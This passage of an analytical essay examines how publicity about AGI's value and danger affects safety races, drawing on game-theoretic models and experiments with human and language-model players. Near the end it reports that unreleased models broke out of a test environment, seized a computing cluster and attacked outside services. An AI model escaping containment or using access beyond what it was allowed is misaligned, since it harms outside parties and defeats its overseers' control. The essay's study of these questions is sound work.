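When all the laboratories work from one shared frontier, none can gain a lead, and each bears the full danger that its own research adds. In Gan's baseline, this slows them as much as a common rule would, and more than just removing speed from the contest would.

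The result concerns the laboratories' average contribution to the shared frontier, so one laboratory could do most of the research and the others almost none without changing the average. The result also assumes no research outside the frontier. Gan doesn't claim that publication would stop a laboratory from secretly diverting its computing power.

Delay is the easiest to measure of the three ways in which real releases fall short. A laboratory that publishes six months late can keep a head start of up to six months. In Gan's baseline, a six-month lead over two rivals who are level with each other raises a laboratory's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%, and this restores part of the incentive to race. Research that a laboratory never publishes could give it a longer lead.

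The third shortcoming is that foreign rivals can read the findings too. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* model, 81% of the trailing country's initial progress spreads to it from the leader. That share comes from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measurement. But if it is roughly right, publication that slows a race between American companies could speed up one between the United States and China. An agreement to publish might have to include both countries, and each would need to believe that the other was holding nothing back.

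### Why the 2013 model gives the opposite answer

In the 2013 model, competitors learn how capable each of them is, which is fixed before anyone chooses. In *Racing to Ruin*, they learn whether a rival has stopped. The difference matters because a leader that finds its rival close behind has a reason to cut safety, while a firm that sees its rival stop has a reason to stop too.

But the kind of information can't be the whole explanation. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms observe each other's capabilities, as competitors with public information do in the 2013 model, yet seeing them sooner still makes pacing easier. Unlike in the 2013 model, a firm can act on what it sees before its rival has won. There, a runner-up can overtake a careful leader by cutting its precautions, and the race then ends. Fudenberg and Koh's models have no finish line. Profits arrive continuously, and a firm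 that breaks away keeps its advantage only until a disaster occurs.

Which description fits AGI depends largely on how sudden and lasting a lead would be. If the first developer could quickly gain a lead that rivals couldn't close, they might see everything it did and still respond too late. In the shortcut example at the start of this section, this would push q below a third. If leads grow over months and rivals can catch up, they have more time to respond, and transparency is more likely to help.

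Someone who accepts the older result can reply that transparency helps only if rivals want to stop, and *Racing to Ruin* supports this. In its model, a firm whose profits are growing faster than the hazard keeps going whether or not its rival has stopped. If both rivals are in this position, monitoring can't make them stop, but it can show each that the other is close behind.

Some governments may feel this way about AGI. *Against racing to AGI* describes and rejects the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

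Neither case quite shows that transparency would fail. *Against racing to AGI* describes a view on which the rivals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both would be better off if neither raced. The shortcut example has the same structure, and there a timely response was enough to sustain caution. Similarly, an official who would gamble rather than lose to a rival that keeps going might still prefer that both sides stop. When stopping is reversible, whether transparency can work depends on whether each side prefers restraint by both to racing by both.

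Monitoring does the least to slow a race when rivals think the danger is small. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms that face a low hazard would rather all race than all slow down, and no amount of monitoring changes that. If governments also thought the danger from AGI was small, each could learn from inspections how close its rival was, but the inspections would give neither a reason to slow down.

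## Whether news of the danger offsets news of the prize

Warnings about AGI usually describe both its power and its danger, because the argument that AGI could ruin everyone starts from how much it could do. A government that believes both will conclude that winning is worth more, and a disaster would be worse, than it had thought. Which of these beliefs affects its behavior more depends largely on whether it thinks its own caution could prevent the disaster.

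### A worse disaster lowers enmity

In the 2013 model, fear of disaster makes competitors more careful. Enmity equals (W − L)/(W − D), where D is the value of a disaster, so a worse disaster makes the denominator larger and enmity smaller. In the earlier example, news of a larger prize raised W from 100 to 200 and left L at 50, which raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75. If the same message also lowers D from 0 to −100, enmity is 150/300, or 0.5 again, and the risk returns to its starting level.

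Armstrong and colleagues don't vary D, but their formulas give these risks for two competitors at µ = 1 when W = 200 and L = 50:

| Value of disaster (D) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| −100 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| −400 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| −1,300 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Enmity started at 0.5 in this example, so to offset the news of a larger prize, the disaster has to get worse by as much as the prize grew. If enmity had started at 0.2, the disaster would have to get worse by four times as much. At 0.8, a quarter would be enough. Competitors that hardly minded losing therefore need to learn of a much worse disaster to undo the effect of a larger prize.

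With private information and µ = 1, even an unlimited fear of disaster leaves the risk at about a third, because competitors still race when enmity is almost zero. When capabilities are public, a strong enough fear removes almost all the risk.

A warning about falling behind still has the opposite effect, because it lowers L without changing D. If D is −100 and the warning lowers L from 50 to −25, enmity rises from 0.5 back to 0.75.

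### When the danger cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, two competitors each decide whether to deploy AGI first. The AGI is worth V and is safe with probability π. Deploying it costs I, and the follower gets a share S of its value. If it isn't safe, both competitors suffer a disaster that costs each of them C. Their expected payoffs are:

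- **Leader:** (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)C − I
- **Follower:** SπV − (1 − π)C

Each payoff contains the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)C, so the loss disappears when a competitor compares going first with going second. The difference is (1 − 2S)πV − I. Going first is therefore better whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2S)π),

however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let I = 30, S = 0.1 and π = 0.75, which puts the threshold at 50. If V = 60 and C = 100, the leader expects −14.5 and the follower −20.5. If a warning raises C to 1,000, they expect −239.5 and −245.5, so going first is still better by 6.

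A leader that ignored its rival would wait to deploy until its own expected payoff was positive. This requires a V of about 81 when C = 100 and about 415 when C = 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region," because competitors in it deploy at an expected loss. The range widens as the disaster gets worse. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives that the region exists whenever C is above IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), which is 15 in this example. Tan prints a different condition, which doesn't follow from the two thresholds, but the error doesn't affect the cancellation.

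News about the prize still has its full effect. A higher V can push competitors past the threshold, and news that the follower will get nothing lowers the threshold from 50 to 40. A message that AGI would bring lasting dominance and might kill everyone would therefore hasten deployment in both ways, and the news of a worse disaster would not delay it.

However, this applies only to news about how bad a disaster would be. News that a disaster is more likely lowers π, which raises the threshold because a competitor is less likely to collect the prize it is rushing for. If π falls from 0.75 to 0.5, for example, the threshold rises from 50 to 75. Halving the chance that AGI is safe exactly offsets a doubling of its value.

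This weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot," a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race by itself. Tan treats such an accident as news about C. A real accident would probably also make failure look more likely, which in Tan's model is a reason to wait.

Tan allows that an accident could also have a political effect, if it led governments to make the deployer pay. A penalty that only the leader risks doesn't cancel out. In the example, a developer that forfeits 60 if its AGI proves unsafe won't deploy until V reaches 75. Tan would collect the money as a deposit before deployment, since nobody could collect it after an existential disaster. The developer would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without a safety certificate. Matching the full harm would take a deposit of 2C, but Tan concedes that nobody could post one for a disaster of that size.

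### Whether a competitor's own care matters

In both models a disaster harms everyone equally, so that can't be why they disagree. In the 2013 model too, D cancels out of the average value of overtaking an equally careful rival, which is s(W − L). But to overtake, a competitor has to take more risk than it did before, and each extra percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff from winning by 1% of W − D. The size of the disaster therefore still affects its choice.

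In Tan's model, going first adds no risk, because the AGI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it and the rival will deploy if the competitor doesn't. More time for safety research would raise π, but a competitor can't gain that time by waiting, because its rival acts at once. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Such a state still weighs the harm of war when deciding whether to strike, so a worse war makes a first strike less attractive.

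The cancellation therefore depends on the rival being certain to go ahead. Tan makes this point when contrasting the model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND in 2025, in which mutual restraint is stable if a disaster would be harmful enough. Competitors in the RAND model can still choose whether to race, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing and each takes the other's acceleration as given.

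Even with Tan's payoffs, fear of the danger can discourage deployment if the rival might wait. In the example with V = 60, suppose each competitor gets 0 while neither deploys, and each is equally likely to be first if both try. When C = 100, a competitor should deploy only if it is at least 83% sure that its rival will. When C = 1,000, it has to be almost 99% sure. A stronger warning therefore gives a competitor a strong reason to hold back, unless it is certain that its rival will deploy.

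In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, competitors' choices do affect the danger, because pausing is safe and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The cost of a catastrophe, C, is in multiples of the value of a safe win, so it can be larger than anything a country could gain. These thresholds apply the paper's rules to two equally capable countries when σ = 0.1, on the assumption that only the winner's precautions count:

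| What the loser keeps if the winner is safe | Value of C above which a joint pause can be an equilibrium | Value of C above which each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When C is 1 in the first row, neither country can leave the race. A warning that raises C to 3 would lead each to pause if it expects the other to, but without that trust, the race could continue. The same warning has more effect in the second row, where the prize is less exclusive. Because C is relative to the prize, news that doubles both the prize and the disaster doesn't change what either country does.

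The leader may pause at a much lower level of danger than the laggard. If one country is ahead by 0.3 and the winner takes everything, the leader pauses at any value of C, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races until C passes about 3.9, because racing gives it an 18% chance of overtaking a leader that has paused, compared with 5% if it pauses too.

The paper argues that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cites open letters by researchers and polls of the public. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The evidence points towards growing fear, but mostly among people who don't decide whether a state races. It also doesn't show whether governments' estimates of the prize have risen just as fast.

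The same explanation fits two earlier results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can pause and restart, a high enough hazard restrains them because a leader that slows down makes itself safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, competitors take less care when the loser's precautions also count toward safety.

Real competitors can probably reduce the danger themselves at some points in a race but not at others. Years before anyone expects AGI, a laboratory can reduce it by testing its model more. A government can't reduce it by waiting if it believes its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system next month. Warnings should therefore restrain competitors more when they come early in a race than when they come at the end.

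### When the disaster falls on the risk-taker

News of the danger might be more effective if competitors expected to bear the harm themselves. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies human players in one.

In the model, two competitors need a fixed number of development steps to win a prize, B. In each round they also share a small income from their existing products. Safe play costs money and moves at normal speed. Unsafe play is free and k times as fast, but a competitor earns nothing in any round in which the authorities catch it. A competitor that always plays unsafe also has a probability p of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned.

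Han and colleagues simulate a population in which competitors tend to copy whoever has earned more per round, rather than assuming that competitors work out their best strategy. Some always play safe, some never do, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. One strategy tends to displace another if it earns more against an even mix of the two.

If the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the payoffs are simple. Two safe competitors finish together and get half the prize each. Two unsafe ones also get half each, but they finish k times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p, so each gets (1 − p)k/2 in the same units. An unsafe competitor that meets a safe one gets (1 − p)k, and the safe one gets almost nothing. This gives two thresholds:

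- Both competitors earn more by playing safe when p is above 1 − 1/k.
- Safe play tends to spread only when p is above 1 − 1/(3k).

When unsafe play is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. In between, competitors would do better if they all played safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway.

Neither threshold contains the prize. A risk-taker stakes the very prize it hopes to win, so doubling the prize doubles both its possible gain and its possible loss. But this is exact only for a very large prize. The full formulas, with the values that Han and colleagues use in one of their charts (100 steps, k = 1.5 and a 50% chance of getting caught in each unsafe round), give these thresholds for competitors that always or never play safe:

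| Prize (B) | Both earn more by playing safe if p is above | Safe play spreads if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 33% | 0% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 77% |
| 20,000 | 33% | 77% |

News about AGI's value makes unsafe play much more attractive when it turns a modest prize into a large one, but changes almost nothing when it doubles an already huge prize. Publicity about that value would therefore do most of its harm early, while competitors still care mainly about their current products.

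These formulas depend on the prize divided by the number of steps, so a claim that AGI is ten times closer has the same effect as a claim that it is worth ten times as much. Han and colleagues suggest that rhetoric about how close AGI is could strongly affect a race, but they leave this for later work.

Once the prize is large, only news about the speed of unsafe play or the probability of disaster, p, can change behaviour much. In the example, safe play spreads only if p is above 78%, so a warning that raises p from 10% to 50% would not make it spread, even though competitors would then be harming themselves by taking risks. With five competitors, the threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe competitor can beat all the safe ones. A prize that attracts entrants would therefore make warnings less effective.

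When the prize is large, it makes little difference to these results if a disaster destroys both competitors' earnings. A safe competitor that meets an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has little more to lose. When the prize is remote, a shared disaster encourages unsafe play. With no monitoring, p must exceed 50%, rather than 25%, for the copying strategy to do better than unsafe play. This is because competitors copy whoever has earned more, and a loss that everyone suffers doesn't put the careful ones ahead, much as in Tan's model.

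The results also depend on who copies whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places competitors in networks. The results barely change when every competitor has the same number of connections, but when a few have many and most have few, unsafe play becomes less common at almost all levels of risk. The paper suggests that regulators could influence the whole field through a few well-connected competitors.

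This kind of race model fits survivable failures better than the end of civilisation. Competitors can learn from a risk-taker's failure only if they see it, and an existential disaster would leave no one to learn. In the model, a disaster also can't cost a competitor more than it has earned. The model therefore gives some reason to think that warnings about bankrupting accidents could work if they were frightening enough, but little insight into warnings of extinction.

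### When only some competitors believe in the danger

So far, every competitor has believed the news about both the prize and the danger. But it may be easier to convince a government that AGI is powerful than that it is dangerous, since powerful products are already on sale and the worst disasters are still hypothetical. None of these models directly describes a race in which everyone believes in the prize and only some believe in the danger, though several suggest what would happen.

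Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams, but they give every team the same level. Their payoffs can still be solved for two competitors that both put W at 200 and L at 50 but disagree about the disaster. The believer thinks it is worth −100, so its enmity is 0.5. The sceptic thinks it is worth 0, so its enmity is 0.75. If each knows what the other believes, the risks at µ = 1 are:

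| Who believes in the worse disaster | Public information, leader ahead by 0.3 | No information |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 33% |
| The leader only | 60% | 16% |
| The runner-up only | 40% | 16% |
| Both | 40% | 0% |

With public information, convincing only the leader of the danger does not reduce the risk, because a sceptical runner-up would overtake a more careful leader. Convincing only the runner-up works as well as convincing both. With no information, neither competitor knows whether it leads, and convincing either one removes about half the risk. But the sceptic wins 56% of the time because it is less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly argues, though informally, that those who dismiss safety concerns may finish first.

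Polborn's model gives a more pessimistic result because the least restrained competitor determines the risk for everyone. In this model, π is the value of winning relative to avoiding disaster, so a competitor that doubts how bad a disaster would be has a higher π. If two competitors both start at π = 0.2 and a warning halves π for only one of them, the risk stays at 12%. It falls to 6.7% only if the warning convinces both, whereas news of the prize raises the risk even if it convinces only one.

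The closest formal treatment of unequal beliefs is an extension of Tan's model in which both competitors accept the danger, but each thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The disaster term no longer cancels, because going first seems to each competitor to reduce the chance of disaster. This adds C(π_self − π_rival) to the value of going first, where π_self and π_rival are the competitor's estimates of the probability that its own AGI and its rival's would be safe. Tan calls this addition the "saviour premium."

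Suppose the follower gets nothing, I = 30, and a competitor thinks its own AGI has a 75% chance of being safe and its rival's a 65% chance. Then the competitors most afraid of disaster hurry the most. If C = 100, the threshold for deployment falls from 40 to about 27. If a warning raises C to 200, the threshold falls to about 13, and at 300 the competitor would deploy an AGI worth nothing just to stop its rival from going first.

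Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It can be correct, since a safer competitor lowers the risk by going first if its rival really is about to deploy a more dangerous system. But two rivals can't both be the safer one, and if each believes it is, a warning that both accept makes both hurry. A warning has the opposite effect on a competitor that thinks its rival is more careful, because a worse disaster gives it more reason to let the rival go first. The effect of a warning therefore depends partly on what competitors believe about each other's precautions, and a general message about the danger of AGI doesn't correct any mistakes in those beliefs.

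## What experiments with people and language models show

Race models assume that competitors work out their best choice and make it. In experiments, people respond less to the size of the danger than these models predict, and they respond quite strongly to what a rival has just done. The experiments give only indirect evidence about how news of a larger prize would affect risk-taking.

### People in a race between two companies

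*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) is the closest test of a race model on human players. Its researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and 340 finished. They played in pairs, each running one company in the game described earlier, in which choosing Unsafe moves a company 1.5 steps instead of 1 but adds to the risk of a setback if it wins. In each round, both players chose at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

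A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average. In each round, players got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. The player who had made more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Everyone also got £2 for taking part.

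Players who tied for first place also faced the setback. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

These are a player's average earnings, in points, if both players stick to one move throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
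|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

If these were the only two strategies, the only equilibrium below a maximum risk of about 51.5% would be for both players to choose Unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, there would be two equilibria, one where both play safe and one where both play unsafe. Above 92.1%, the only equilibrium would be for both to play safe. Players in the group with a 10% maximum should therefore always choose Unsafe, while players in the other two groups should choose whatever they expect their rival to choose.

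The prediction changes if players can also copy their rival's last move. Always playing Safe is then never an equilibrium, because a player can choose Unsafe once, return to Safe and finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who does this faces a 10% risk of setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for a tie. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, players choose Unsafe almost throughout in every equilibrium. When it is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so neither ever plays Unsafe.

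The last column below gives the share of Unsafe choices that *Humans Are More Diverse* reports for a simulated population that can use these copying strategies.

| Maximum risk | People analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round | Unsafe choices in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People did not behave like the simulated population. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They could fit their model to the data only by assuming a lot of noise in people's choices.

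The 8-point gap between the 10% group and the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but only just. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the others had played, and recruited it later. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. In regressions that allow for nationality and for the pairing of players, the gap is no longer significant. (One caption in the paper has the direction of the gap reversed, but the paper's tables agree on the figures above.)

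This is discouraging for anyone who hopes warnings will slow a race, although the most anyone could lose was a few pounds. Only the risk-taker suffered the setback, and a maximum six or nine times as high made little difference to people who had passed a test on the rules.

The simpler prediction, with only two strategies, is somewhat more accurate at the higher risks. Within pairs, winners who often chose Unsafe tended to have rivals who did too, and this correlation was stronger when the maximum risk was higher, as one would expect if some pairs settled into caution and others into risk-taking. When the maximum risk was 10%, people were far more careful than either version predicts, even though both players would have earned slightly more by always choosing Unsafe.

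### Does falling behind make people careless?

The paper's title states its main finding, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The researchers looked for an effect of race position only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. In the regression most favourable to the finding, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter when both players had just chosen Safe. The p-value is 0.048, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 without a control for the player's first move.

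In simpler regressions, which give position the same effect whatever the players did last, players who were ahead instead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly so. Even in the favourable regression, the estimates link a lead with more unsafe play when the player's own last move was Unsafe.

The results may be unclear because unsafe moves are faster, so people who like taking risks tend to be ahead. This could hide a tendency for others to take risks when they fall behind. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

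The rules also give a player who is behind a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose collects the higher pay for Unsafe at no risk. Weak competitors in the 2013 model are in a similar position, since their recklessness matters only if they win. This would not apply to a laboratory that could ruin itself with a careless test while a rival finished first.

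The rival's last move had a much clearer effect. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high when the rival had just chosen it. Players' attitudes to risk, measured by which of six gambles each person picked, did not predict how they played.

If the finding about position is right, publishing rivals' progress would make laggards less careful and leaders more careful. The net effect would depend on how often laggards overtook leaders. The experiment didn't measure the net effect, because every player could see the rival's progress in every race.

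Publishing what precautions rivals take may matter more than publishing how far along they are. In the models where transparency works, each competitor holds back because it expects that if it cuts corners, a rival will too. Many people in this experiment did seem to respond that way, but the same response can spread carelessness once one person cuts corners. People who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

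### Do distant laggards give up?

In Fudenberg and colleagues' model of a patent race, a firm two or more steps behind drops out. If real competitors also dropped out when they were far behind, publishing a large lead might make a race less intense.

*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) tested a version of that model with 94 people and 470 races. In each round, both players invested 0, 1 or 2 units in research, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 points. The first to accumulate 16 units won 20 points, worth five Canadian dollars. If both invested, each also gained one unit from the other's research. Players could see everything their rival had done. Races began either level or with one player two or four units ahead.

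Players invested about 1.7 units per round when level, 1.5 when leading and 0.9 when behind. Those who started ahead won about 95% of their races. Laggards tried less hard, as the theory predicts, but many kept going. They also invested less with practice. In sessions that began with long races, their average fell from 1.10 to 0.95 after the switch to short races. In sessions that began with short races, it fell from 0.97 to 0.59. These averages include rounds in which laggards were only one unit behind, where the theory predicts that they will keep trying some of the time, so players who were further behind quit more often than the averages suggest.

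An older experiment, David Zizzo's *Racing with Uncertainty* (2002), found less sign of quitting. In its test of the 1987 model with the same main title, leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not come close to a monopoly as the gap widened.

Laggards invested less in the patent races and perhaps took more risks in the AI race, which is consistent because the incentives differed. Research cost money in the patent races, so quitting saved some. In the AI race, Unsafe was both faster and better paid, so a laggard gained nothing by slowing down. A real laboratory that learned it was far behind might cut its spending and also take less care with the research it still funded.

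### Hiding rivals' progress, and changing the prize

*Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) reports an experiment in which 96 students competed in pairs. In each of a contest's ten periods, a player could pay $1 to draw an innovation of random quality, and the best draw of the contest won $10. Each student played eight contests with a public leaderboard that showed the best score so far and eight in which players saw only their own scores.

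Players bought 11% fewer draws per contest with the leaderboard (7.54) than without it (8.50). The leaderboard also widened the gap between how often leaders and followers bought draws. With it, when the leading score was 15 or below in the last period, leaders bought another draw 20% of the time and followers 63%. Without it, players whose own score was 15 or below bought another draw 33% of the time if they were in fact ahead and 42% if they were behind.

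This gives some support to the idea that seeing a rival can make a competition less intense. But the theory that Hudja and colleagues tested predicts that a leaderboard should increase the number of draws in long contests. They also cite simulations by Lemus and Marshall, based on contests at the data-science site Kaggle, in which leaderboards increase the number of entries. The students could also choose only how hard to work, and could not work faster by being less safe.

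Deck and Kimbrough (2017) comes closest, among the experiments that Hudja and colleagues review, to testing the effect of news about the prize. Nobody in that contest knew whether the innovation was possible, so learning that rivals had failed so far made success look less likely. Hiding this information led to better innovation. News of a rival's breakthrough would presumably encourage everyone. But this is information about whether the prize can be won, and the players had no safety to give up.

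Other researchers have changed the reward. According to the literature review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people in tournaments often take more risks when more of the reward goes to the winner, and when they are unlikely to win. This fits the prediction that an exclusive prize is more dangerous than a shared one, although the review gives no sample sizes or effect sizes. Kassab and Xie describe a 2018 experiment by Aghion and colleagues in which stiffer competition in the product market led firms that were level with their rivals to invest more, and firms that were behind to invest less. A more exclusive prize should affect investment in roughly the same way, because stiffer competition usually makes it more valuable to pull ahead of a level rival.

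### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models through the two-company race, with each model playing against itself. Its researchers compared 60 sequences of play from each model with those of the human players:

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
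| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

Most of the models played in less varied ways than people did. When the researchers grouped similar sequences, they found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, but three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, because about half of its play fitted none of the patterns.

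The models also responded to danger in different ways. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every level of maximum risk. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100% of the time at the lowest maximum risk and 54% of the time at the highest. Claude Opus 5 chose it almost every time at the lowest and almost never at the highest, which was closer to the simulated population's behavior than people's choices were.

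The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies. The two GPT models they tested did not become steadily more or less careful as the number of companies rose. This is weak evidence about the effect of adding companies, because the payoffs also changed with the number of companies.

None of this is good evidence about how human developers would behave. The models may not even have understood the game. The researchers checked comprehension in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

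Changing the prompt to describe a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious also raised Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played. The paper's title refers to frontier models, but five of the seven tested are small, cheap versions. The prompts also don't reproduce how a laboratory makes decisions about safety, which involves many people arguing over months with jobs and money at stake.

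### An experiment on news about the stakes

None of the studies covered here varied what players knew about the stakes while keeping the stakes the same. In the July 2026 experiment, each group was told the true maximum risk and offered the same prize.

Raising the prize in that game would be a poor test, because a player who takes risks could lose the prize itself, as in Han and colleagues' model. Under the game's payoffs, raising the prize from 50 points to 200 would move the lower threshold only from 52.5% to 50.8%, and the upper one from 87.4% to 95.4%.

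A better test would let a disaster hurt both players. Suppose each starts with 100 points and loses them if there is a disaster. The prize is either 100 or 300 points, with equal probability, and everyone knows this. Researchers then tell half of the pairs which prize they are playing for. The loser keeps its 100 points if there is no disaster, so enmity is 0.5 with the small prize and 0.75 with the large one. Players who aren't told should act as if the prize were 200, which gives an enmity of about 0.67.

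If the rest of the game follows the 2013 rules with µ = 1, the formulas predict these risks of disaster:

| What players hear | Private capabilities | Public capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The prize is 100 | 56% | 42% |
| Nothing | 60% | 52% |
| The prize is 300 | 62% | 56% |

Learning that the prize is large makes the race more dangerous, but learning that it is small reduces the danger by more, so telling players the truth slightly lowers the risk on average. In this model, accurate information about the prize is harmful only when it reveals that the prize is larger than expected.

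If players' choices varied as much as they did in July 2026, reliably detecting the predicted rise of 4 points would take roughly 470 players in each group, and more once the researchers allowed for the pairing of players. News of the large prize would be more surprising if that prize were rarer. If only one race in ten had it, uninformed players with public capabilities would run a 45% risk, and the news would add about 12 points.

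Researchers could use further groups to test the other predictions about publicity. They could tell only one player in each pair, to see whether convincing one competitor is enough to speed up both. They could give the loser part of the larger prize, which should make the news less dangerous or even reassuring. Or they could announce a larger prize and a worse disaster together, as most warnings about AGI do.

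## What follows for publicising AGI's strategic value

Until someone runs such an experiment, advice about publicity has to rest mainly on the race models. Most of them assume that precautions slow a competitor down, that its capability stays fixed during the race, that it acts as a single decision-maker, and that everyone knows the enmity, capability range and decisiveness. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about each assumption.

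### Does safety cost speed?

Some precautions slow down developers or their AI systems. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to add once the rest of an AI system works, and a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Developers also can't train a new model on the chips they are using to test the last one.

But carelessness can also slow a developer down. According to a 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July, took over a computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused part of its training for two weeks. Better containment might have taken less time overall.

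If precautions slow teams half as much as the 2013 model assumes, the effect is the same as doubling µ. With two competitors and enmity of 0.5, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk of disaster from 56% to 19% with private information and from 42% to 23% with public information. The race would therefore be much less dangerous, but publicity could still do harm. At µ = 2, news that raises enmity to 0.75 adds about 7 percentage points to the risk with private information and 10 with public information, compared with 6 and 15 at µ = 1.

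Competitors may respond to more productive safety research by moving faster, which offsets part of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if laboratories kept their old pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

### Does capability stay fixed?

Emery-Xu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that technology races are usually too short for a state to greatly increase its military budget. Their article also contains evidence against it. The United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966 to win the space race, and Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two.

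AI developers can also catch up during a race. The Internet Governance Project (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI executives privately warned Washington about "distillation," in which Chinese firms train systems on the outputs of advanced US models. Limits on chips and electricity slow a lagging developer but don't stop it from catching up.

How publicity changes the risk depends on who gains capability. If capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by 0.3, news that raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 increases the risk from 40% to 60%. If the runner-up also invests more and halves the gap, the risk reaches 80%. If the leader instead invests more and doubles its lead, the risk falls to 20%, below where it started. Publicity is therefore worse than the 2013 model implies if it brings money to laggards, and may be better if it brings money to the leader. But extra money for either could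 bring AGI sooner, which Bostrom expects to leave less time for work on controlling it.

### Does each competitor decide as one mind?

Real competitors are internally divided. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow down their own employers' work. The US government was also inconsistent. The Internet Governance Project recounts that in an executive order of 2 June, the government asked companies to submit new models for voluntary review and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and it lifted the controls on 30 June.

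Still, dissent inside a company changes what it does only if the dissenters can stop something. The signatories' employers went on releasing models.

Every faction in an organisation can use news about AGI's stakes to argue its case. A message about AGI's power and danger may strengthen cautious staff if they can block a launch. But if enthusiasts can start a programme without anyone else's consent, they may set the pace for the whole organisation, much as the least restrained competitor does in Polborn's model. This assumption could therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate how much such news increases risk-taking.

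### Does everyone know enmity, µ and m?

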